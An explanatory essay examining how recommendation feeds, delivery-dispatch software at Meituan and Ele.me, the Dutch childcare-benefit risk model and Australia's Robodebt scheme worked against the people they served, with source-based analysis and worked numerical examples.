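The main objection to these feeds is that stated wishes can be as misleading as clicks, because people describe the person they would like to be. The researcher who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix and returned it unwatched had stated a clear preference for it. A feed built on such preferences might drive people to another app without leaving them better informed.

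What users say they want also depends on who is asking. Participants often repeated the chatbot's suggestions and sometimes pasted them in as answers. Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly form their preferences during the interview. Those preferences may not last long, either. One participant in Kim and colleagues' study pointed out that somebody might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

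Kim and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know people's true preferences, but argue that choices made with time to reflect come closer than quick reactions do. As a check, they turned each participant's coins into a ranking, which was closer to the feed the participant later built than to the engagement ranking. This suggests that people were not answering at random, though they could still have been consistently expressing their aspirations.

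Brown's philosophy suggests instead that an aspiration can belong to a person even if they fail to live up to it. The addict's wish to quit is still his own when he keeps taking the drug. A wish that arises in conversation can be genuine too, like the lawyer's wish to paint. But deferring to every second-order desire would be a mistake. Someone who wishes they didn't love romance novels, only because their friends sneer, may be more themselves when reading one. It also matters who runs the interview, because a platform could have its chatbot suggest whatever is most profitable.

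Better evidence would come from what people do after they choose. In the screen-time experiment, most people kept their limits to the end, which is hard to explain as a wish to look good. Researchers could give people both a feed they had described and an engagement-ranked one for several months, and record which they opened and which they were glad to have opened. If people kept returning to the feed they had described, the objection would be much weaker. But if they drifted away from it, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might never have seriously wanted that feed or might have wanted it and given in to temptation.

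### Resisting and retraining the feed

Most people can't have a feed built for them, so they try to influence the one they have. *Platform-use motivations and bridging social capital in recommendation-driven social media* describes three broad ways users resist algorithms: avoiding them, obscuring the data they learn from, and curating their feeds to counter the algorithms while still using them. Some countries also give users a legal right to turn recommendations off.

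ChinAI's *Resistance in an Algorithmic Society* (2021) summarises a Chinese article about people who tried the first two. They belonged to a group on Douban, a Chinese review and discussion site, that opposed dependence on technology and gained nearly 16,000 members within months. Xia Xi shopped through an account she shared with her partner and mother-in-law, so that the platform could not easily tell who wanted what. Chen Zi followed the news through RSS, a format that delivers new items from sources the reader has picked. Stan used only the web versions of two social networks because they were slow enough to stop him scrolling endlessly.

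Users can curate a feed from within by pressing "not interested" or changing which posts they react to. *Why Users Rebel Against Algorithms* lists both among everyday forms of resistance. Their effect on the feed depends on how the platform weights each signal, which users cannot see. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds and then presses "not interested" may have sent one signal in the video's favour and one against it. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study said that liking a single conspiracy theory post had brought a flood of similar ones.

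Many users still think they have some control. *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media* reports that young adults in Jamaica and the United Kingdom felt watched by algorithms but also tried to master their feeds through what they chose to view, follow or ignore. Their accounts show that people try to control their feeds, but not how much the feeds change as a result. To measure that, researchers could ask a random half of a group to press "not interested" on a certain kind of video, then compare how many such videos each half received.

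Other users never try. Brown cites research finding that many people see no value in the controls platforms offer, and one participant in Kim and colleagues' study complained that platforms hide these controls in the settings. The research Brown cites covers only existing controls, as Brown points out, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of one kind. People might take more interest in outside ranking services they could connect to their accounts, or in a recommender they could talk to.

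Understanding an algorithm is not always enough to control what it shows. In *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, a study of eating disorder content on TikTok, one participant knew that watching such videos would bring more of them but still found them too compelling to scroll past. Their feed came to consist of videos about either recovery or weight loss. Knowledge may even make people more willing to follow recommendations. *Resistance or compliance?* reports an experiment in which people who were more aware of algorithms relied on them more readily, apparently because awareness made them feel in control. That confidence may be justified for someone who uses recommendations to find recipes, but it would not have been for the TikTok participant.

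Leaving altogether can cause its own problems. One member of the Douban group uninstalled social media apps and then became anxious about missing what everyone else was discussing. The group's founder, A' Bi, at first had to hide her phone to read or study, but later found that time passed slowly enough for her to feel her own existence. She had started the group after reading a paper about food delivery workers, who would lose their work if they uninstalled the app that directs them.

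## Delivery riders and the shrinking deadline

Software tells China's food-delivery riders which orders to carry, how long they have and what they lose if they are late. This is algorithmic management, in which software does work that a supervisor used to do. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu published a six-month investigation arguing that the software kept making riders go faster. It drew partly on interviews with about 30 riders for Meituan and Ele.me, the two companies that dominated the market. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020) is an English translation of the investigation.

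Jin Zhuangzhuang, who had managed a Meituan delivery station, told Renwu that the longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A newspaper comment carried by Beijing Review gives 60, 45 and 39 minutes and attributes the figures to the platforms' data. The comment was a response to Renwu's article, so it is only a partial check on his figures. Average delivery times across the industry fell by less, about 10 minutes between 2016 and 2019.

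Renwu linked the shorter limits to road accidents. In the first half of 2017, Shanghai's traffic police recorded roughly one rider killed or injured every two days. Police in Chengdu reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties in 2018. Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), which includes parcel couriers in its Shanghai figures, gives 117 accidents, 9 deaths and 134 injuries for 2017, or one casualty every two and a half days.

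None of these figures shows whether each trip became more dangerous, because the numbers of riders and orders were also growing fast. The riders' accounts are better evidence that deadlines mattered. One rider in Shanghai said he rode against the traffic on almost every order, which saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every traffic law.

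### How an order reaches a rider

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), most of them Meituan engineers, describe the company's dispatch software in *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*. Every 30 seconds, the software collects the new orders in a city. For each rider who might take an order, it works out the best sequence of pickups and drop-offs with that order added. It scores each match on factors including how late the deliveries would be and how much further the rider would travel. It then has less than ten seconds to look for the set of assignments with the best total score.

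The score combines several aims, each with its own weight, like the formula that ranks a social media feed. Here the weights change during the day. Meituan averages past results for each city and time of day, adds an adjustment that reflects managers' priorities, and uses the result as a target. When performance falls short of the target, the weight on that aim changes:

new weight = γ × shortfall + (1 − γ) × old weight

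The constant γ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the weight responds. If γ is 0.2, the old weight is 0.50 and the shortfall is 0.80, the new weight is 0.56, so the software gives that aim more importance in the next round. Past performance therefore helps set the standard for later performance, although this rule determines who gets an order, not how long the rider has to deliver it.

The software also learns from riders directly. Its planned sequences were of little use if riders ignored them, so the engineers used inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people are aiming for from what they do. The model gives each possible sequence a cost, based on distance, time, complexity and the rider's preferences, and assumes that

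P(sequence) = e^(−cost) / sum of e^(−cost) over all possible sequences

If two sequences have costs of 1 and 2, the model predicts that riders will choose the first 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the weight given to distance, time and the other factors until the model assigns the highest possible probability to the sequences riders actually chose. Another model learns from experienced riders which orders go well together. The riders' skill thus becomes part of the software, much as the craftsman's skill became part of the factory machine in Marx's account.

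The model learns the order of the stops, not the streets between them, so copying riders would not teach it to break traffic laws. Several riders told Renwu that Meituan's navigation had sent them against the traffic, in one case for nearly two kilometres, but a video blogger who tried the job found a simpler explanation: the app was giving her walking directions.

Managers can also override the software. Jin said it stopped assigning orders to a rider at 12, but in bad weather managers could assign more by hand, up to 26. An Ele.me supervisor told Renwu that the purpose was to make every rider work at the limit of their speed and ability.

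### What lateness costs

At the time of Renwu's investigation, gig riders, who could choose their orders, lost half the fee if they were even a minute late. Riders attached to a station worked fixed shifts and faced penalties based on their overall record. A Meituan rider in Hunan said he lost 0.1 yuan per order if his on-time rate fell below 98 per cent, and 0.2 yuan if it fell below 97.

If that deduction applies to every order in the month, a rider with 800 orders can be late 16 times without losing anything. The seventeenth late order takes the on-time rate below 98 per cent and costs the rider 80 yuan, more than ten times a typical fee. Late orders also reduced the station's share of the delivery fees, so supervisors had their own reasons to press riders.

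Bonuses added to the pressure on riders. One Meituan gig rider needed 200 orders in a week, 97 per cent of them on time, to reach the "Gold" rank and a bonus of 220 yuan. The count went back to zero the following week.

The rules could also punish riders who took no risks. Shi Shen, who said he had never run a red light at work, broke his ankle in July 2019 when a van hit him. While he was in hospital, his account disappeared, and his station said the system had deleted it because he was not working enough. He needed that account to claim on the accident insurance he had been paying for.

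### A deadline that learns from haste

These penalties give riders a reason to arrive early, which can create a feedback loop that shortens the deadline. Suppose the limit for a delivery is 40 minutes and riders finish 5 per cent early to be safe. The company then sets the next limit at their average time, and riders again finish 5 per cent early. After n rounds the limit is 40 × 0.95ⁿ minutes. If only half the riders hurry and the rest use all the time allowed, the limit is 40 × 0.975ⁿ minutes.

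| Rounds | Limit if everyone hurries | Limit if half hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 min | 40.0 min |
| 1 | 38.0 min | 39.0 min |
| 5 | 31.0 min | 35.2 min |
| 10 | 23.9 min | 31.1 min |

No single rider can stop the deadline from shrinking. If one rider in a thousand uses the full 40 minutes while everyone else hurries, the next limit is about a tenth of a second longer than it would have been. That rider alone risks a fine, for a gain that all the riders share. Riders who hurry to avoid a fine shorten later limits for everyone, including themselves.

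This is an illustration, not a record of how Meituan set its limits. Renwu reports that riders' own data help to push them faster. But Jin said the cuts came in three "speed up" notices from the company, which sounds more like managers' decisions than a model gradually adjusting itself. Both could be true, since managers might see that most riders finish in 45 minutes and then make 45 the rule. Records of what Meituan based each new limit on would settle the question.

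Delivery time limits could also fall for harmless reasons. Huang Hao (2020), an accounting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argues in *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈* that machine learning was the more important cause, but that the growing number of riders also contributed. With more riders on the road, one of them is more likely to be near the restaurant.

Better planning can also save time, but it probably doesn't explain the whole fall in delivery times. Liang and colleagues report that delivery times fell by 21 per cent between 2019 and 2022, and that the distance per order fell from 2 km to 1.5 km. At 25 km an hour, the legal maximum for electric scooters, riding half a kilometre less saves 72 seconds, while a 21 per cent cut to a 30-minute delivery saves more than six minutes. The rest must have come from other changes, such as shorter waits at restaurants, better-combined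 orders or faster riding.

### Alienated work

Riders face algorithmic alienation in the social sense, because their effort becomes data that a company owns and uses to direct them. Xiao Feng (2022), a Marxist philosopher, argues in *数字技术资本化与劳动新异化* that much digital work looks voluntary but is compulsory. People choose longer hours and harder tasks because they fear the company will otherwise no longer need them. His examples are mostly office workers, but a rider who takes extra orders to keep a weekly rank is in a similar position.

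Chen and Zhang add that game-like rewards lead workers to judge themselves by the platform's measures. Zhu Dahe, a rider who had come to Beijing from the countryside, at first obeyed every traffic rule and lost pay every day for lateness. He concluded he was not good enough for the job. Later he was rarely late, and riding against traffic no longer bothered him much.

But many riders had chosen the work over something worse. A Fei, for example, had delivered for KFC, where he could earn at most 5,000 yuan a month. As a Meituan gig rider, he made about 10,000 yuan a month before 2017, but his pay later fell as subsidies ended and more people joined.

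### The companies' account

Meituan was always open about wanting speed. Its founder, Wang Xing, said in 2016 that deliveries usually arrived within 28 minutes and called this a good use of technology. Liang and colleagues describe the dispatch system as a win for everyone involved. They report that between 2019 and 2022, the number of orders a full-time rider delivered each day more than doubled, while Meituan's spending on rider pay fell by $0.64 million a day.

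That saving is about one US cent per order across 60 million daily orders, so riders who delivered twice as many orders may well have earned more. The paper does not report riders' earnings, hours or injuries, so it does not show whether they were better off overall. Some of the improvement may also have come from growth, since Meituan's order numbers doubled between the two years compared and denser orders are easier to combine. In controlled tests, two of the system's components each cut travel distance by only about 1 per cent.

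The companies also had to satisfy impatient customers. *Faster deliveries and smarter order assignments for an on-demand meal delivery platform* (Mao et al., 2025) treats keeping customers as a critical priority for platforms and studies how early and late deliveries affect repeat orders. But faster service can make people less patient. A customer in Shanghai told Renwu that he used to watch television while he waited 45 minutes for his food. After 26 minutes became normal, he called a rider five times about an order that took more than half an hour.

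China Labour Bulletin's *Food delivery workers need a trade union to push for real change* (2020) blames cut-throat competition between Meituan and Ele.me, which began in earnest in 2016. A company that gave its riders more time might have lost orders to the other. This supports Marx's explanation more than Wiener's, because the companies knew they were asking for speed and had a financial reason to continue.

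Safety was one of Meituan's stated aims, but some of its safety measures backfired. The app stopped riders at random to show them safety videos. One rider pulled over to watch, and a speeding bicycle hit him and sprained his ankle. In spot checks called "Smiling Action", riders had five minutes to stop and photograph themselves in helmet and uniform, or face a fine of 300 to 1,000 yuan. The checks could come in heavy rain or during a rush. As with the sleep reminder, the company added a safety measure but left the main incentive unchanged.

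It was also hard to tell who was responsible. A labour researcher quoted in The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* said that companies tell striking workers "it's just the algorithm", and that workers cannot answer because they know nothing about it. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has studied riders since 2017, told Renwu that the platform makes the rules and programmers implement them.

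### Extra minutes and official orders

Both companies responded within about a day of Renwu's article. Ele.me let customers offer riders another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as shifting responsibility to customers. Sixth Tone reported that Ele.me also promised not to punish late deliveries by riders with good records. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports that Meituan apologised and promised eight more minutes per delivery, lower penalties and extra time in dangerous weather.

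Extra minutes help riders at once, but if a feedback loop is shortening the limit, it will continue. In the illustration, adding eight minutes to a 24-minute limit raises it to 32. If everyone still finishes 5 per cent early and the company still resets the limit to the average delivery time, the extra time is gone after six rounds.

In July 2021, seven government agencies issued guidelines on riders' pay, insurance and deadlines. The agencies urged platforms to pay riders more than the minimum wage and to relax delivery times. They also told platforms to aim for a middle value instead of using the "strictest algorithm" as their standard. This rules out judging every rider by the fastest one, but it still allows platforms to use an average, and the time limit in the illustration shrinks even though the company uses the average.

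A floor would work better. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that Meituan makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. One comes from a machine-learning model, which considers the order and the local supply of riders. The other three are "protection times":

- The first reflects the city's geography and traffic.
- The second adds up how long each step usually takes, from cooking to the final ride.
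- The third depends mainly on distance.

If the distance estimate for a trip is 34 minutes, the limit cannot fall below 34 minutes, however fast riders go. The second estimate is a less reliable safeguard, because the time a step "usually takes" may be based on riders who were already hurrying. Its reliability therefore depends largely on how often Meituan updates the protection times and which data it uses. Caixin also noted that the changes might not fix unrealistic or unsafe routes.

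In November 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies told platforms not to shorten delivery times in ways that increase accidents and traffic violations. Hema (2024), Alibaba's grocery chain, uses similar language in its algorithm notice, *盒马骑手配送算法原理及信息处理情况说明*. The company says it does not aim for the shortest time, gives new riders easier orders and adds time for bad weather or difficult terrain. This is the company's own description, and Hema may not be typical. During a typhoon in 2019, people contrasted it with the big platforms because it stopped deliveries.

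In 2025 Meituan said it would phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of the year. Meituan and a new rival, JD.com, also said they would pay social insurance for full-time riders. These promises address two of the worst problems in Renwu's article, the fines and the weak cover for injuries. Their effect on riders' speed depends on what replaces the fines, because a rider who loses points and then receives fewer orders still has a reason to hurry.

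### What is known about riders' conditions

An independent survey and company data differ widely on how long riders work. In the 2020 survey, conducted by the Beijing Yilian legal aid centre and cited by Caixin, more than 95 per cent of riders worked over eight hours a day and 28 per cent worked twelve. A government report from the same year, which used Meituan's data, found that nearly six in ten riders delivered for less than four hours a day, according to a summary on the news site Huanqiu (*未来五年约需三千万网约配送员*).

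Both could be right, because Meituan's data appear to include people who deliver only occasionally, while a labour centre's survey is more likely to reach those who depend on the job. Meituan also counted delivery time, which may leave out time spent waiting for orders. Full-time riders matter most for judging the harm, since they deliver a large share of the orders and cannot easily leave.

*中国外卖!"跑"出万亿元大市场*, an article by the state news agency Xinhua (2025), describes a day's work by Song Mengke, a rider in Fujian province. He collected his first order at 7 a.m. and delivered his fifty-third at 8 p.m., earning 326 yuan. He averaged an order about every 15 minutes and earned about 6 yuan per order, or 25 yuan an hour. Journalists chose him for a largely admiring article, so his day may not be typical.

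China Labour Bulletin (2023) is more critical. Its *中国外卖行业研究报告* calls the years up to 2016 a golden period for riders' rights and 2017 to 2021 a squeeze. It describes the regulation since then as late and the companies' response as passive. Riders' own views can be more mixed. In a comment printed in Sun Ping's *过渡劳动*, a book based on fieldwork from 2017 to 2024, the rider Feng Xihang thanks the platforms for providing jobs. He thinks delivery need not be very hard work, but that the pressure on riders keeps making it harder, especially when they have too little protection against injury and death.

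The best evidence on whether the reforms worked would be the number of accidents per million deliveries before and after each change, along with the time limits in force. The platforms and the police hold most of those figures.

### Workers outside China

*Good Gig, Bad Gig* (2019), by Alex Wood and colleagues, surveyed 679 platform workers in South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa who did remote jobs for clients rather than deliveries. *算法权力在管理领域的研究回顾、探索与展望* (2024), a review of research on algorithmic power by 包, 马 and colleagues, reports that these workers had considerable freedom and variety in their work. The software evaluated their results through ratings and did not direct each step. But they had little power over clients, and many worked irregular hours and suffered overwork, lack of sleep and exhaustion.

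So workers under algorithmic management can also become exhausted outside China, in jobs other than delivery, and without a minute-by-minute deadline. Both groups depended on ratings and could not easily turn down work. The study does not show that software caused the exhaustion, since freelancers had demanding clients long before platforms existed.

Feedback from workers' behaviour can also improve their terms. 包 and colleagues cite research by Meijerink and Bondarouk in which couriers kept refusing orders from restaurants with bad reputations, and the algorithm raised the delivery fee until someone accepted. Meituan's gig riders could also refuse orders when Renwu interviewed them, but the platform limited the choice of those who refused too often, and many riders said that somebody else would always take the job.

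## Benefit checks that accused their own claimants: the Netherlands and Australia

In the 2010s the Dutch and Australian governments used software to find overpaid benefits, and both demanded money from many people who did not owe it. The Dutch tax office used a model that learned from past claims, while Australia's welfare department used a fixed calculation that anyone could do by hand. Comparing the two is a fairly good way to test whether an algorithm has to learn from data before it can work against the people it serves.

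### How the Dutch model chose claims to check

Dutch parents who work or study can claim between a third and 96 per cent of the cost of registered childcare, and those with the lowest incomes get the highest share. The tax office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so parents who were paid too much must repay the difference.

Paying first and checking later also made fraud easy. In one notorious case, a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for tougher action on fraud since 2011, and the case strengthened their argument. In April 2013 the tax office began using a "risk classification model" to select which childcare and rent benefit claims its staff should check.

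The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax office trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model compared each new or changed claim with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance from home to nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The more a claim resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Each month, before payments went out, the system sent the highest-scoring claims to staff, who could not see why it had picked them.

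In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister explained how the model learned (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Analysts and enforcement staff chose the indicators, and the model recalculated their weights as new examples came in. It also used indicators in combination. For instance, two people registered at one address could be a parent and child or two adults without children, so the model combined the number of residents with the number of children. Because the weights kept changing and affected one another, the ministry could not say afterwards how much any single indicator had raised someone's score.

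One indicator was nationality, and not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, though not enough on its own to make it high. The tax office dropped this indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using it had been unlawful and discriminatory. Another was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the tax office used to tell how long they had been in the country. Removing nationality alone would therefore not have stopped the model from treating newcomers differently.

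An official study, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compared the childcare claimants whom staff checked because of the model with all childcare claimants:

| | Selected by the model | All claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Not Dutch | 21% | 4% |
| Living with a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

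According to the study, people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This probably explains part of the pattern. But the tax office already had a separate check that selected claims only for their large amounts, which didn't require information about where claimants came from.

### A small fault and a whole year's benefit

Staff, not the model, decided who was entitled to a benefit. Until October 2019, they applied the law so strictly that a missing document or a small shortfall in the parent's own contribution could invalidate the entire claim.

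In an invented example, two parents each have childcare costs of €12,500 a year, and each pays the nursery €100 less than they should.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Share paid by the government | 96% | 33.3% |
| Benefit received | €12,000 | €4,163 |
| Repayment for the missing €100 alone | €96 | €33 |
| Repayment if the whole claim is invalid | €12,000 | €4,163 |

The strict rule turns a debt of under €100 into one of thousands, and the poorer parent owes almost three times as much as the richer one for the same fault.

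Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that if parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, officials automatically recorded that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they could no longer repay in instalments. These debts led to some families losing their homes and some parents losing their jobs or divorcing. Amnesty also reports that the tax office had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its new fraud detection methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

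The strict rule also affected what the model learned. The tax office manually checked every claim from people on a watch list and used the verdicts to train the model. If an official rejected a claim over a missing signature, it could enter the training data as an incorrect claim, and similar parents might score higher the next time. Through retraining, the harshness of the law could thus affect which cases were selected in future, even if the model predicted the officials' verdicts accurately.

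### How much of the harm came from the model

Official figures suggest that the self-learning algorithm played a smaller part in the affair than in the common account, in which it accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, reports that the model selected nearly 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people. About 26,000 of those claims were for childcare. Only about 5,500 of the people selected were also recognised victims of the childcare affair. The government has now recognised more than 43,000 victims, so the model had selected roughly one in eight of them, or somewhat more if later recognitions included other people it selected.

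Many of the remaining victims came under suspicion through a team that looked for organised fraud. It investigated childcare providers, and officials then checked the parents who used them. The junior minister said this work did not use the model, but the later analysis found that a screening team involved in starting such investigations had received the model's risk scores. The model therefore had some influence beyond the claims it selected, though nobody has measured how much.

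Officials also profiled people without using machine learning. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they used a simple database search to find all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, and investigated them all.

The 2024 study also tested whether staff treated people more harshly if the model had selected them. It compared 600 childcare claims selected by the model with 600 that staff had checked because the amounts were high, and found no sign of harsher treatment. Among parents who had not fully answered a request for documents, staff sent a reminder in 71 of the 221 cases selected by the model, but in only 14 of the 197 others. When they sent no reminder, they moved directly to cutting or stopping the benefit.

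This comparison has limits. The benefits office's own staff examined the files, although two outside professors reviewed the method. The staff did not judge whether the model had selected the right people. And although foreign claimants faced the same harsh procedure as others once selected, they faced it more often because being foreign made them more likely to be selected.

Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the claims the model selected. This doesn't show that the model was good at finding fraud, because an honest mistake also counted as an incorrect claim. The tax office would have needed to check a random sample of claims in the same way to find out how much the model improved on chance.

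### How an average creates a debt

Australia's scheme, later known as Robodebt, began as a Department of Human Services proposal and entered the 2015 budget as a way to recover benefits overpaid as far back as 2010–11. Claimants had reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had a total for the year. The software compared the two by spreading the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains.

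Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 with no income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, which assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work. The claimant truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but now appears to have hidden A$13,000.

The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. In this simplified version, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone with no income receives A$600, someone earning A$1,000 receives A$200, and someone earning A$2,000 receives nothing. Three people with the same annual income then get very different results:

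| Earnings | Benefits claimed | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 every fortnight | All year | A$5,200 | A$5,200 | A$0 |
| A$2,000 and nothing in turn | All year | A$7,800 | A$5,200 | A$2,600 |
| A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Second half only | A$7,800 | A$2,600 | A$5,200 |

All three have reported their income correctly and have the same annual figure on their tax records. Averaging works for the first person, whose earnings are steady, but the department cannot tell from the annual total which of the three it is dealing with. Steady earnings all year were also less typical among claimants. An expert who examined averaging for the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

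The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. Not everyone paid in full, and The New Daily (2023) puts the amount wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. The government elected in 2022 says there were more than 500,000 victims.

### Accusations that people could not answer

An agency that wants money back normally has to show that it paid too much. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof by treating the average as sufficient evidence and leaving the claimant to disprove it. Someone who received a notice in 2017 about work in 2010–11 might have needed payslips from a café that had since closed. The department was usually better placed to ask employers for payroll records, but that would have taken staff time, which the automatic notices saved.

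Dutch parents also had to prove their innocence, often without knowing what they had done wrong. Amnesty reports that when they asked which information was incorrect or which document was missing, the tax office consistently refused to explain. The official handling a file could not explain why the model had selected it. In July 2017 the tax office also wrongly told the data protection authority that nationality was not a reason for extra checks on childcare claims. The director of the benefits office did not admit until April 2019 that the office's earlier statements had been incorrect or incomplete.

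Both countries had appeal procedures. The Dutch model selected nearly 93,000 claims, which led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. These numbers may be low partly because many people accepted the correction, but it is also hard to challenge a decision without knowing the reason for it. When parents did reach court, judges accepted the strict reading of the law until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019.

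Australians who challenged their debts sometimes won, but each decision settled only one person's debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Appeals can correct an automated rule only if someone is required to change the rule when the same objection keeps succeeding.

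The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in decisions made with AI. Their caution seems reasonable after the Dutch and Australian cases.

### Warnings and responsibility

Both governments kept their systems running after others had pointed out the harm. In 2016 and 2017, four Dutch advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The Dutch national ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the tax office's approach was disproportionately harsh. The tax office continued the strict practice until October 2019 and used the model monthly until November.

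A parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. A second inquiry reported in February 2024 that the state had been blind to people and to the law. A speech at the report's presentation, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2024), acknowledged that officials had not acted on warnings and that fighting the system had been hopeless almost from the start.

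Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, the financial regulator, but the government persisted until November 2019. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. An outside law firm reached a firmer conclusion in a 2018 draft, which the department never had finalised. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

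A Royal Commission led by the judge Catherine Holmes then heard 115 witnesses, including mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Its 2023 report found that the scheme was unfair and illegal. In the preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes calls averaging a "patently unreliable methodology" and writes that she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. She recommended that the authorities investigate some of the individuals involved.

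Automation made responsibility easier to avoid in both countries, but in different ways. In the Netherlands, the analysts who built the model could say that it only ranked claims, the staff could say that the law left them no choice, and ministers could say that officials had assessed every case. Each statement was at least partly true, yet together these groups produced ruinous bills for minor faults. In Australia, often no official reviewed the calculation before the notice went out, so the people who approved the scheme and kept it running were more clearly responsible. Both governments also wanted the checks to bring in money, which would support a Marxist argument that cost-cutting, rather than technology, was to blame.

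### Where compensation stands

Repairing the damage has taken longer than the Dutch model was in use. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government statement from March, says that 69,000 people had applied and that the government had recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is just over €40,000. About 19,000 parents had asked for more, for example because they had lost a house or a job, and 3,300 had received it. Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to handle their cases, so the government asked them to choose a faster route.

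One of these routes is also too slow. The foundation that runs it was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The foundation needs to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027.

The number of families harmed is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on accounts from seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If NRC's sources are right, the true number of victims may be closer to 23,000. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the findings. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this too,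 and the extra cases delayed help for people who had been harmed. The ministry replied that it could not establish a number without reassessing every file. The government does not plan to ask for the money back.

For some families even a large payment is not enough. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the tax office had reclaimed or withheld just over €200,000, only part of it rightly. The office also seized part of her pay, leaving her €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She received €197,092 in compensation and said it all went on debts. A court in The Hague later ruled that the state must also compensate her three children, though the court treated the family as an exceptional case.

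Australia settled with Robodebt's victims in 2020 for A$1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation, which would be less than A$300 each for 400,000 people. Victims reopened the case after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### What learning added

Robodebt shows that an algorithm can work against the people it is meant to serve without learning anything. Its arithmetic never changed, and it raised unlawful debts against about five times as many people as the Dutch model ever selected.

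In the Netherlands, machine learning mostly affected who faced the strict rule and how hard it was for them to find out why. The model directed officials towards poor, single and foreign parents, and the officials' verdicts could reinforce that pattern. But the rule that turned a €100 shortfall into a €12,000 debt came from how people read the law. The same model would still have discriminated under a milder rule, but it would have ruined far fewer families. Many families would have suffered under the strict rule even without the model, as those caught up in the organised-fraud investigations did.

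Because a fixed rule makes the same error every time, one successful challenge can help others it harmed. Once the court had found that averaging alone could not establish a debt, the same reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other people. The Dutch model's weights, however, changed as it learned. Even if a parent had managed to prove that the June version was unfair, that would have shown much less about the version that selected someone else in September.

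### The case for automatic checks

Governments have good reasons to use software to check benefit claims. About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, too many for staff to check each claim by hand. Some of the fraud was real, as the Bulgarian case shows. The director of the benefits office also said the model was meant to catch mistakes before they grew into large repayments, which would have helped parents as well as taxpayers.

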